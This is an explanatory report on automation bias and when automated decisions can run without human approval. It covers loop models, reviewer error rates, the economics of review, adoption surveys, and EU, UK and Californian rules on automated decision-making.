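# Automation Bias and Fully Autonomous AI Decisions

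## What it means for a machine to decide alone

A fully autonomous decision is one that a computer system makes and carries out without a person approving that particular case. Online shops use such decisions to choose which products to display, and advertisers use them to buy space, often because the choices are too small and frequent for employees to review each one. In fields such as medicine and hiring, organisations tend to have a person accept or reject what the software proposes, in order to catch mistakes. But psychologists have found since the 1990s that people often follow automated advice when it is wrong, a tendency they call automation bias. This complicates the argument for keeping a person in charge, since a check that rarely catches mistakes takes time and adds little safety.

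### One decision under three arrangements

A shopper searches an online clothing store for a rain jacket. The store sells 400 of them, and software uses past purchases to estimate how likely she is to buy each one. It ranks the jackets by that estimate, and the first appears at the top of the page.

Under human approval, the ranking is only a proposal. A merchandiser, the employee who decides what the shop displays, accepts the top jacket or replaces it before the shopper sees anything. Many policy documents call this "human in the loop". PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, a 2020 guide from Singapore's data protection regulator, defines it the same way, with no decision taking effect until a person actively approves it. Shoppers would not wait that long, so a store that wanted approval would have the merchandiser approve a batch in advance, such as the forty jackets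 that may appear at the top this week.

Under human monitoring ("human on the loop", or "over the loop"), the software fills the slot immediately. The merchandiser supervises the stream of decisions by watching sales, returns and complaints, and can step in. If she notices at noon that the top jacket has sold out in most sizes, she removes it, though by then several thousand shoppers have seen it. Each recommendation is already a fully autonomous decision, because nobody approved it.

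Under full autonomy, nobody monitors the decisions as they are made. An online shop's software picks a jacket, shows it, records whether the shopper clicked, and adjusts the next ranking. PDPC calls this "human-out-of-the-loop" and gives product recommendation as an example, along with an airline whose demand forecasts feed straight into its scheduling software. PDPC's definition allows no human override, but the shop in its worked example still reviews the whole arrangement at intervals. Somebody is still responsible for the system but doesn't look at individual cases.

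The boundaries are less clear for AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of steps by themselves, because a single task can contain many decisions. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, distinguishes four levels of human involvement: a person approves every action, approves significant steps, approves only critical steps, or merely observes and perhaps audits the results later. An agent that restocks the clothing store might search suppliers' catalogues freely but need a person's approval before it pays. Whether such an agent "decides alone" therefore depends on which decision is meant.

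### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to take the absence of a warning as a sign that all is well, instead of checking other available information. The idea comes from aviation in the 1990s, when airliners were gaining computers that navigated, calculated fuel-efficient routes and diagnosed faults. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka began a research programme with NASA on how crews used them. The term appears in the subtitle of *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996). Two years later, the same researchers and colleagues tested pilots in simulated flights. Their paper, *Automation Bias*, described the problem as crews treating the computer's cues as a "heuristic replacement" for looking carefully at the evidence themselves. A heuristic is a mental shortcut, and this one usually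 works because the aids are usually right.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on the programme, distinguishes two ways the shortcut can fail. A commission error happens when a person follows an automated instruction without verifying it, or despite other information that contradicts it. An omission error happens when a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. Suppose the clothing store keeps a list of products that manufacturers have recalled. If the software proposes a recalled jacket and the merchandiser approves it without checking the list, she makes a commission error. Now suppose the software also flags unsafe products, but one day it fails to flag a recalled jacket. A merchandiser who has come to assume that unflagged products are safe will make an omission error by letting the jacket through.

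Skitka built both kinds of error into one experiment. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Out of 100 events, the aid gave no prompt for six and a wrong instruction for six others. Skitka had told these students that the gauges were always accurate but the aid was not, so they had enough information to respond correctly to all twelve.

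The design also helps to separate automation bias from complacency, accident investigators' term for crews who stop checking their instruments because they assume all is well. General inattention cannot fully explain the missed events, because Skitka's unaided students faced the same six unprompted events and missed almost none, while the aided students missed more than two on average. Complacency concerns how closely people watch, while automation bias also covers what they do with information already in front of them, as when the merchandiser reads the recall notice and still follows the software. The two overlap most in omission errors, and some researchers have proposed treating them as one phenomenon.

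Regulators use "automation bias" more loosely. IMDA, as quoted by Computer Weekly, defines it as a tendency to "over-trust" a system that has been reliable in the past. But reliance is a behaviour, and it doesn't require an attitude of trust. A merchandiser may distrust the software and still approve everything because she has 4,000 jackets to review before lunch.

People also sometimes rely too little on automated systems. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) showed that people who had watched a statistical forecasting method make mistakes often went back to a human forecaster, even when they had seen the method outperform the human. They lost more confidence in the algorithm than in a person who made the same mistake. Algorithm aversion is one cause of under-reliance, which means rejecting or discounting a system's output when following it would have been better. Over-reliance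 means accepting the output when it is wrong.

To measure the two, researchers usually ask a person for a judgement, show them the system's advice, and then ask for a final decision. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the results into four outcomes. This report uses "under-reliance" for the one the paper calls "incorrect self-reliance".

| First judgement and advice | Person keeps the first judgement | Person switches to the advice |
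|---|---|---|
| Person right, system wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Person wrong, system right | Under-reliance | Correct reliance on the system |

The method cannot measure reliance when the person and the system agree from the start. A count of overrides (changes a person makes to the system's decision) is also not enough to tell which cell a reviewer is in. A merchandiser who changes one proposal in a hundred may be approving a poor system's proposals without enough scrutiny, or may be correctly agreeing with a good system.

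An older set of terms covers the same ground and also accounts for the people who design the work. In a 1997 paper that the field still uses, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished the use of automation from its misuse (over-reliance) and its disuse (neglect). They traced much disuse to false alarms, because operators who have heard too many stop responding to the real one. They also described automation "abuse", in which designers and managers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the human operator. The merchandiser with 4,000 approvals before lunch has a job of that kind, so it would be odd to blame the results on her psychology alone.

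### What "low harm" can mean

Proposals to let machines decide alone nearly always limit them to decisions where errors do little harm. "Little harm" can mean several things, and a decision can be harmless in one sense but not in another.

The most obvious factor is how much harm a single error could do. PDPC suggests that organisations place each decision on a grid of the probability and severity of harm, and it contrasts a hospital's wrong diagnosis with a clothing store's wrong recommendation. In its worked example, an online shop recommends food products. The severity is low because customers still decide whether to buy, and PDPC concludes that no human needs to be involved even if wrong recommendations are common.

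Reversibility is a separate matter. A shopper can return a jacket, but IMDA classes sending an email, making a payment and permanently deleting data as irreversible. A small error that nobody can undo may deserve more caution than a more expensive one that a refund would fix. Under *Article 7* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission must consider how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome before it adds a use of AI to the law's high-risk list. Damage to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible under the article.

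It also matters who loses from a bad recommendation. If the software recommends a jacket that nobody wants, the store loses a sale and has a strong reason to fix the fault. But if it steers shoppers towards a jacket that costs more and is no better, the store gains at the shoppers' expense, and its sales figures look excellent. Under the same article of the AI Act, it also matters whether the people affected can opt out, and whether they are in a weak position because of age, knowledge or economic circumstances.

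Then there is the number of decisions, which PDPC's grid leaves out because it considers harm to one individual at a time. The expected total harm is

total harm = number of decisions × chance of an error × cost of an error.

Suppose a store makes 100 million recommendations a year, one in five is poor, and each poor one costs the shopper five cents in wasted time or overpayment. The expected loss is one cent per recommendation, or $1 million a year. Now suppose a lender decides 1,000 applications and gets 2% of them wrong, and each error causes a $5,000 loss. The lender's expected loss per decision is $100, which is 10,000 times the store's, but its total loss is $100,000, a tenth of the store's.

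The FTC (1980), the US agency that polices unfair business practices, told Congress that it does not pursue trivial harms, but added in a footnote that a small harm to a large number of people may be substantial. The harm must also outweigh any benefits of the practice, and consumers must not have been reasonably able to avoid it, so a poor recommendation that shoppers can ignore would often not qualify as unfair.

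A large total does not by itself justify human approval. If a merchandiser spent ten seconds checking each of those 100 million recommendations, the work would take about 278,000 hours. At $20 an hour, it would cost more than $5.5 million to prevent at most $1 million of harm. Checking the ranking rule would cost far less than checking its outputs, and it suits software because a fault in the rule recurs in every decision the rule affects.

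Multiplication does not capture some harms. In PDPC's example, so many investors follow a stock-picking algorithm that they all trade at once and make the whole market more volatile, even though each recommendation might be sensible on its own.

### Calibration and distribution shift

Whether a system can safely act alone depends partly on whether its stated probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the events happen. For example, if the clothing store's software gives each of 1,000 recommendations a 3% chance of purchase, about 30 should end in a sale. A system can make many mistakes and still be calibrated, provided its stated confidence is low where its mistakes are frequent. Calibration is therefore useful to anyone who wants to use the system's confidence to decide which cases a person should see.

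Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. Software trained on data from three wet springs may predict demand for rain jackets inaccurately in a drought, and it may still display 3% when the correct figure has fallen to 1%.

### Three positions

Ivanov (2022) argues in *Automated decision-making* that full automation suits quick, standardised, frequent decisions in a well-defined context, when a wrong decision does little damage.

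A second view is that humans should still approve decisions, at least the ones that matter. IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions by AI agents. It concedes, however, that continuous oversight of everything agents do becomes impractical at scale, and that automation bias is a growing concern as agents become more capable.

The third would give each case to either the machine or the person, not both. Its best-known form is selective automation, in which the system decides the cases where it is confident and sends the rest to a person. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) provide some support for this approach. They pooled experiments on human–AI decision-making and, as *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) reports, found that humans and AI together did not, on average, beat the better of the two alone, though results varied by task.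 This is a reason to doubt joint decisions, but it does not show that anyone can tell in advance which cases should go to the machine and which to the person.

These positions rest partly on values, such as how much a small loss to a stranger should count, but much of the disagreement is about facts. Requiring human approval is worthwhile in many more places if reviewers catch most of a system's errors than if they catch few. The case for it also depends on whether people's overrides make decisions better or worse on balance, and on how much harm recommendation, demand forecasting and ad buying can do once the small losses are added up. Full automation looks much less attractive if autonomous systems tend to fail when conditions change and nobody is watching closely enough to notice.

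## The case for full automation when mistakes are cheap

Supporters of full automation start from the number of small decisions that a large business makes. *Managing AI Decision-Making Tools*, a 2021 *Harvard Business Review* article by Ross and Taylor, calls these "micro-decisions", a term from an earlier book that Taylor co-wrote. Each one concerns a single customer, product, supplier, asset or transaction, and a business may make millions of them a day. An example is which jacket a store shows one shopper first, as opposed to how much it spends on jackets this spring.

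Ross and Taylor want managers to stop making such choices and instead make "decisions about decisions" by setting the rules, parameters and algorithms that produce them. Instead of picking jackets, the merchandiser at the clothing store might bar the software from promoting any jacket that has sold out in most sizes, or have it give more weight to returns. She would change those settings when the results disappointed her. Her judgement would still shape the rankings, with each choice affecting thousands of them.

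They also argue that mixed arrangements are harder to design than people assume. Blue Polaris' *Managing AI Decision-Making Part 1* quotes their example of a driverless car with no steering wheel, whose passenger names a destination "and hopes for the best". If the car has a wheel, its designers must work out when the driver might need to intervene, how much warning to give, and what information would help. The comparison is a good reason not to assume that human involvement makes a system safer without extra design work, but it doesn't show whether the car without a wheel would arrive safely.

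### Four ways to manage automated decisions

Ross and Taylor describe four models, and Blue Polaris, a consultancy, illustrates them in a series of posts about its clients. In the "human in the loop" model, software provides information and a person decides. One client managed several service suppliers, so the consultancy built a tool that summarised how each was doing, and the managers decided which ones to call that week.

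In the "human in the loop for exceptions" model, software decides most cases and refers the rest to a person. Blue Polaris' *Managing AI Decision-Making Part 2* gives the example of mortgage applications, where software verifies many kinds of income automatically. When it cannot verify one, an employee assesses only that item and enters the result, and the software reruns the rest of the decision. The consultancy prefers this to having the computer recommend an answer for a person to accept or override. A person reviewing recommendations may have to decide too quickly to investigate every part of them.

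"Human on the loop" suits decisions that cannot wait for a person. Blue Polaris' *Managing AI Decision-Making Part 3* describes an insurer whose sales agents used a mobile app that chose extra products to offer while they were still talking to the customer. The marketing team saw how the app was selecting offers, tested rival strategies against the current one, and changed the app's behaviour. Blue Polaris reports that 98% of agents adopted the app and that upsell results rose by more than half, although these are a consultancy's figures for its own work.

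In a "human out of the loop" system, people set objectives they understand but don't know how the system will change its decisions in response. Blue Polaris' *Managing AI Decision-Making Part 4* mentions automated bidding, which advertisers use to buy online space, because it can involve too many players and parameters for a person to follow. The consultancy rarely sees such systems among its own clients, which are mostly large, established and often regulated companies.

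People in charge of on-the-loop systems understand what they are adjusting better than people in charge of out-of-the-loop systems do. The insurer's marketers could see why the software chose an offer and correct it, while a manager who gives a bidding system a new target has to wait to see the results.

### Which decisions qualify

Each of Ivanov's five criteria for leaving people out of a decision removes a different reason to include them. A quick decision leaves no time for review. If decisions are standardised, one rule can cover many cases, and if they are frequent, the firm soon has enough results to estimate how often the rule fails. Small consequences limit the loss from each failure. A well-defined context makes it more likely that new cases will resemble those the system learned from.

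Ivanov would keep a person in or on the loop for complex decisions with uncertain outcomes and significant ethical issues, and would have humans make decisions that require high transparency. Ivanov draws on economics, law, operations management and other fields to work out which arrangement should suit which decision, but the paper is conceptual and does not measure how the arrangements perform.

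A newer scheme sorts decisions by only two criteria, ambiguity and risk. It comes from *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a June 2026 briefing from MIT CISR, a research centre at MIT's business school. Ambiguity is low when the data clearly determine the answer, and high when several interpretations are reasonable. Risk is low when a wrong decision has little impact and the company can reverse it.

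| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Low ambiguity** | Routine: automate, with a person responsible for watching patterns | Consequential: automate within set limits, with people monitoring and handling exceptions |
| **High ambiguity** | Exploratory: let people experiment with AI and judge what it produces | Strategic: people lead, and AI supplies analysis and options |

The briefing's main example is One New Zealand, a telecommunications company that had more than fifty AI agents running in early 2026. One agent helps with the routine decision of choosing the audience for a marketing campaign. It turns a marketer's description of the customers she wants into a database query, which has cut the time to create an audience by 60%. Marketers still review these audiences before a campaign starts, so the briefing's example of a decision suited to automation is not yet fully automated.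 MIT CISR treats the review as a stage that teams may drop as they gain confidence.

The company gives its agents more freedom in customer service, which the briefing lists as high-risk. Agents resolve more than 60% of customer questions in its app, and some can act for the customer, such as by upgrading a plan. The company concluded that having a human answer every question would slow the service without necessarily improving it. Instead, it sets limits in advance, the strictest of which is that an agent must never get a customer's price wrong, and it tests each agent on a small group of customers before using it more widely. This scheme therefore allows automation even when the stakes are high, provided that the right answer is clear and someone can write down what the agent must not do.

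A task can also change category. Marketers at One New Zealand first had agents draft campaign material, which people could correct before anyone outside saw it. They are now developing campaigns that agents run from start to finish and adapt to customers' behaviour, which MIT CISR counts as a move from exploratory to strategic decisions. The change raises the risk because it removes the review between drafting and publishing, even though drafting itself is no more dangerous than before.

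MIT CISR built the matrix from 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies, and One New Zealand approved the material about itself. The interviews are a reasonable basis for describing how managers think about the problem, but they do not show that using the matrix reduces mistakes, because the researchers did not compare companies that use it with companies that don't.

### When a review pays for itself

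The economic argument compares the price of a review with the losses it prevents. Suppose a firm knows how often its system errs alone and how often errors remain after a person has checked. The gap between those rates is the chance that a review prevents an error, and multiplying it by the cost of an error gives the average saving. Review is worth paying for only if

(error rate without review − error rate with review) × cost per error > cost of review.

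Suppose a system is wrong 5% of the time and a reviewer brings that down to 3%, preventing two errors in every hundred decisions. If each review costs $0.50 in wages and each error costs $2, an average review saves 0.02 × $2 = $0.04. That is less than the review costs, so the firm should automate. The break-even point is the cost of review divided by the reduction in the error rate, or $0.50 ÷ 0.02 = $25. Review is worth paying for only when an error costs more than that.

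The same rule can favour human approval. The lender in the earlier example got 2% of its decisions wrong, and each error cost $5,000. If a reviewer caught only a quarter of those mistakes, she would save an average of $25 per application, enough to pay for half an hour of her time at $40 an hour.

The result depends heavily on the reviewer. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that she catches and corrects, and *s* the share of its correct decisions that she changes to wrong ones. The error rate falls by

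*e* × *c* − (1 − *e*) × *s*.

Because the system is usually right, the reviewer has many more chances to overturn a correct decision than to fix a wrong one. In the table, the system's error rate is fixed at 5% and the cost of review at $0.50.

| Errors caught | Correct decisions spoiled | Error rate after review | Break-even cost per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | $10 |
| 40% | 0% | 3% | $25 |
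| 20% | 0% | 4% | $50 |
| 40% | 1% | 3.95% | about $48 |
| 40% | 2% | 4.9% | $500 |
| 40% | 3% | 5.85% | None: review adds errors |

Automation bias lowers the share of errors that a reviewer catches, and under-reliance raises the share of correct decisions that she changes to wrong ones. Either can make review not worth doing. If a reviewer catches 40% of errors, the benefit vanishes once she does this to about 2.1% of the correct decisions. Past that point, review adds more errors than it removes, so it isn't justified even when errors are serious. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) reports that human involvement can reduce accuracy in practice, even as it increases the uptake of automated decision-making.

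The rule gives every error the same cost, so it undervalues a reviewer who misses most small mistakes but catches the rare disaster. Even so, a reviewer cannot save more than the system's errors cost. In the worked example, those errors cost an average of 5% × $2 = $0.10 per decision, so a fifty-cent review would lose money even if the reviewer caught every one. A firm can therefore reject review whenever it costs more per decision than the errors do, without knowing how good its reviewers are.

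Managers who decide against reviewing every case can still check a sample, which is the practical appeal of Ross and Taylor's "decisions about decisions". Reviewing all of a million decisions would cost $500,000 and prevent $40,000 of losses. Reviewing 10,000 chosen at random would cost $5,000 and, if the reviewers judged those cases accurately, would measure the system's error rate to within about half a percentage point. If the sample led engineers to a fault in the rule, and fixing it cut errors from 5% to 3%, the firm would save the same $40,000 and pay only for the sample and the repair.

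### How common full automation is

Most organisations have not fully automated their decisions. Roy (2026), an analyst at S&P Global Market Intelligence, reports survey results on decision optimisation, software that works out the best action given an objective and limits such as a budget. Almost half of organisations (46%) were using AI for it, but only 22% had a fully automated deployment, meaning one with little or no routine human involvement. Most commonly, AI informed decisions and people stayed involved. One likely reason is lack of confidence, as only 17% of enterprises fully trusted their own AI's predictions, down from a quarter in 2023.

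Roy recommends automating high-volume decisions with low risk and complexity, such as restocking from a demand forecast or approving small expense claims. Firms most often used end-to-end automation for financial transactions (36%), financial planning and analysis (33%) and asset valuation (31%). These percentages exceed the overall 22%, so they probably describe narrower groups of respondents. Asset valuation is not obviously low-stakes. Roy's explanation is that such decisions can be made from numbers, without subjective judgement. In MIT CISR's terms, these firms seem to choose which decisions to automate at least as much for low ambiguity as for low risk.

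Newer surveys give figures from 2% to 59%, largely because they measure different things. The 2% comes from a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulate British finance. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that completed the full survey had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy, while 46% had systems that could act within predefined rules. A clothing store's recommendation software would arguably belong in that last group, so the 2% understates how many firms let software act without case-by-case approval. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) also gave a figure of 2% for full autonomy, but it counted uses of AI, not firms, so the matching figures don't show that autonomy stayed the same over those two years.

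*87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Depending on the type of AI, between 54% and 59% said their teams' AI could act within defined rules without routine review or finish whole processes without human approval. The question combines narrow and broad autonomy, and the answers reflect what respondents believe their systems do.

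The accounting and consulting firm EY worked with Oxford Economics to survey 1,754 business and government leaders. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) reports that 83% used AI agents for lower-risk internal work, as supporters of selective caution would hope, but 41% also let agents make or approve material business decisions. Retailers appear far more restrictive in PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026), where 90% let agents look things up but not take actions. That figure doesn't cover the older ranking and pricing software that shops may already run without approval.

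*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) describes two surveys of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In July, 75% either allowed some changes to live software based on automated tests alone or were preparing to within a year, but in August the figure was 56%. Such a large drop in one month may partly reflect who answered, but the surveys don't support the idea that firms steadily hand over more as they gain experience.

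### What the argument takes for granted

The cost rule treats errors as independent, meaning that one wrong decision does not make the next more likely. An error rate of 5% could mean that one decision in twenty goes wrong every day, or that every decision goes wrong on one day in twenty. The average is the same, but a shop can more easily refund a few customers each day than all of them on the same day. Software can fail in the second way because it applies the same rule to every decision, so a change in conditions can make them all wrong at once.

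Errors must also be inexpensive to reverse. Roy mentions refunds, reprioritisation and reassignment as typical remedies for the decisions that are safe to automate. An error stays cheap only if the firm can fix it before the damage spreads. Many firms may be unable to stop an agent in time, since only 65% of respondents in EY's survey said they could halt one or revoke its access immediately.

The firm also has to be able to detect its mistakes. It cannot estimate an error rate from errors that leave no trace, such as when the software never shows a jacket to a shopper who would have bought it. Nobody complains, and the records look normal. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* quotes a warning from a global industry survey that "errors become harder to detect" as decision-making becomes more automated. Of EY's respondents, 99% reported at least one agent problem or near miss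 in the previous year that required intervention or repair. EY did not assess how serious these were, and respondents could report only the ones that somebody had noticed.

The most disputable assumption is that the firm bears the full cost of errors. Suppose that each error in the worked example costs the firm $2 and its customer another $30. Review would then cost $0.50 and prevent an average loss of 0.02 × $32 = $0.64, so it would be worthwhile for the two of them together. But the firm's share of that loss is only $0.04, so it automates.

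Common definitions of low risk make it easy to overlook harm to customers. British financial firms told the Bank of England in 2024 that 62% of their AI uses were of low "materiality". In rating a system, they could consider how many customers it affected, its size in money, and its potential effect on the firm's own solvency and financial performance. A mistake that seriously harmed a few customers could rate low on all of these. MIT CISR asks companies to make explicit who bears the consequences of a decision, yet it describes high risk as financial, operational or reputational impact. Concern for reputation protects customers from some errors. It may help explain why One New Zealand is so strict about prices, which customers can check against their bills, but customers have no similar way to check whether an agent recommended the best plan for them.

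## The case for human approval, and where the law requires it

Governments don't leave human review entirely to firms, partly because a firm that counts only its own costs will skip some reviews that would protect its customers. European, British and Californian law all give people some protection when software makes an important decision about them, though often through human review afterwards rather than approval beforehand. The main arguments for involving a person also differ on whether that person should step in before or after the decision.

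### What a person can add

People sometimes have information that the software lacks. A loan officer may know that an applicant's income fell because the local factory closed for repairs and has since reopened, while the lender's model has only the bank statements. Tony Bader, co-founder of a technology company, argues in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) that businesses often gain an advantage by noticing what a model could not detect, such as an unusual local situation. This is a good reason to require human approval only if the reviewer has other information or time to find it, not if she has ten seconds to look at the same data as the software.

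A second argument is that someone should have to answer for the result. Nobody can discipline software or make it explain itself to an applicant, but an employee who signs a decision can lose her job for carelessness. Still, a company can be legally responsible for a decision whether or not an employee signs it. Requiring a signature can also wrongly shift blame onto an employee who had little control over the automated system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

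People also have a claim to put their side of the story to someone who can change the outcome, and would have one even if the software were more accurate than any human. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that the outcome of a legal procedure can be assessed only through another legal procedure. Where there is no independent answer to check a decision against, accuracy alone cannot justify it, and a fair hearing has to be part of the justification. But the hearing can come after an automated decision, and most people whose loans are approved will never want one. The argument therefore supports a right of appeal more than human approval of every case, except when a decision does harm before an appeal can be heard, as when an agency stops paying someone's rent.

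Finally, a person may catch an error that nobody foresaw. Engineers can set limits against the failures they think of, but a reviewer might notice that a letter demands payment from a customer who has died. Such errors can justify review even when they are rare. If one decision in 100,000 causes a $1 million loss, these errors add an average of $10 to the cost of each decision. A reviewer who caught half of them would save $5 per case, ten times the cost of the fifty-cent review in the earlier example. Approval also slows the harm from a faulty rule, because each wrong decision must wait for a person to approve it. Both benefits depend on the reviewer staying alert through thousands of routine cases. Bader warns that employees who repeatedly accept a machine's output may lose the expertise they need to recognise an exception.

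### Article 22 of the GDPR

The GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or "similarly significantly affects" them. Whether the article applies to an automated decision therefore depends on how seriously the decision affects an individual, not on Ivanov's other criteria for automation, such as speed and frequency.

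The Article 29 Working Party, a group of EU data protection regulators, explained the test in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017, revised 2018). A decision has legal effects if it cancels a contract, denies someone housing benefit or refuses them entry to a country. Other decisions count if their effects are comparably serious. Examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application and automated decisions about jobs, health services or university places.

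Lawyers disagreed about whether the "right" in Article 22 was a ban. In IAPP's *Did the WP29 misinterpret the GDPR on automated decision making*, a lawyer contrasted the Working Party's view with that of the UK regulator, which had described a right that individuals could choose to exercise. On the regulator's reading, a lender could automate its decisions until somebody objected. The Working Party held that Article 22 prohibits such automated decisions from the start unless an exception applies. According to Barczentewicz's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), the EU's highest court endorsed the prohibition in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment.

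Under three exceptions, an organisation may automate a significant decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention afterwards, express a view and contest the decision. The Working Party accepts that the number of cases can make automation necessary, as when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications for one job and cannot practically find suitable candidates without software to remove the irrelevant ones.

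An organisation cannot escape Article 22 by adding a person who merely passes on the software's answer. The Working Party requires meaningful oversight, not a "token gesture", by someone who considers all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision. *SCHUFA*, a case about a German credit agency that calculated scores for lenders, went further. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that the court asked whether the automated score had decisively shaped the lender's decision, even if an employee could have decided otherwise. A decision may therefore be "solely automated" in law if its reviewer has a strong automation bias, though Laux and Ruschemeier add that outsiders can almost never prove whether a human really made the decision.

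Ordinary targeted advertising usually falls outside Article 22. The Working Party accepts that online advertising involves solely automated decisions, but it considers the effect of a typical advertisement too small for the article to apply. Its example is an advertisement for a mainstream online fashion shop, aimed at women aged 25 to 35 in the Brussels region who are likely to be interested in clothes.

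That can change with the circumstances. The Working Party would consider how intrusively a company tracks people across websites and devices, what those people expect, how it delivers the advertisement, and whether it exploits a known vulnerability. If someone in financial difficulty keeps seeing advertisements for high-interest loans, they may sign up and fall further into debt. Personalised prices could also count if they were high enough to keep someone from buying a product. Whatever the size of the effect, people have an unconditional right to stop a company from profiling them for direct marketing.

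The test concerns the effect on one person, so small losses like those of the clothing store's shoppers would probably not meet it, even if they added up to a large total.

### The proposed changes to Article 22

Article 22 may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would rewrite the article to say when solely automated decisions are permitted. *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), from EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects that this would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

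The Commission also wanted to settle when automation is "necessary" for a contract. The Working Party considers it unnecessary if an effective and less intrusive method exists, which leaves a lender unsure whether it may automate a decision that its staff could make. Under the proposal, a human's ability to make the decision would not rule out automating it.

National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, have been more cautious. The Council's May 2026 draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again described a right not to be subject to such decisions. It kept the point about contracts, but only in a recital, an explanatory passage that can guide interpretation but is not binding. Barczentewicz, who favours looser rules, thinks the Commission's clarification would have been more useful in the article itself.

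EU governments agreed their negotiating position in October 2026. Negotiations on a final text could begin only once the European Parliament had agreed its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. On November 19, a coalition including the French human rights league (LDH) was still urging legislators not to sacrifice citizens' rights to simplification (*Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026). The original Article 22 therefore remains in force.

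### Britain and California

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with looser rules, which took effect in February 2026. California's privacy agency issued regulations on "automated decisionmaking technology" in 2025. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until January 1, 2027 to comply.

| | EU, Article 22 | UK | California |
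|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Those with legal or similarly significant effects | Same test | A list: financial and lending services, housing, education, work and healthcare |
| Can a firm automate them? | Only under an exception | Usually, with safeguards | Yes, with advance notice and often a right to opt out |
| Human review | On request, under the contract and consent exceptions | On request | One way to avoid offering an opt-out is to offer a human appeal |
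| Advertising | Outside the rule unless its effect is serious | No special exemption, so the same test applies | Expressly excluded |

The UK has largely replaced its ban on fully automated decisions with a right of appeal. A British lender can reject applicants automatically without first fitting the decision into one of three exceptions, but it must tell them about the decision and let them challenge it before a person. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information, such as health data. The right of appeal fits the argument that people deserve a hearing better than the argument that a reviewer should catch errors before they do harm, because it protects only those who realise something went wrong and complain.

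California's list is easier to apply than a test of significance, but it cannot adapt to unusual cases. Article 22 might cover advertisements for high-interest loans that target people in financial trouble, whereas California's rules on automated decisions exclude all advertising. Earlier drafts covered some behavioural advertising, which targets people based on their past activity, but the agency dropped those provisions. Californians can still use a separate privacy right to stop businesses from sharing their data for advertising across websites.

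British regulators also distinguish between kinds of advertising, but in the rules on cookies and similar tracking. Barczentewicz reports that in May 2026 the UK's data protection regulator advised the government to stop requiring consent for low-risk activities, such as delivering an advertisement and limiting how often a person sees it, but to keep requiring it for tracking and profiling people across services.

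The Californian regulations apply only to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A business that employs such a reviewer avoids the rules entirely, which gives it a reason to take review seriously but also a reason to describe hurried approval as careful.

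### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems rather than individual decisions, and sorts the systems by risk. It bans a few uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring. High-risk systems must meet detailed requirements, including ones for documentation, accuracy and human oversight. Some other systems, including chatbots, mainly have to be disclosed as AI, and most of the rest are subject to few requirements.

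An AI system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that falls under EU safety law, or because its use appears on a list that includes education, employment, credit scoring and migration. Laux and Ruschemeier cite a Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. The list covers software that targets job advertisements, but not product recommendation, demand forecasting or ordinary ad buying.

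Article 14 requires the companies that develop high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Developers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article describes as the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first time EU law has explicitly named a cognitive bias. Under Article 26, the organisations that use the systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

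Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require a person to approve each decision. Effective human monitoring may be enough. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition on a street camera, where at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

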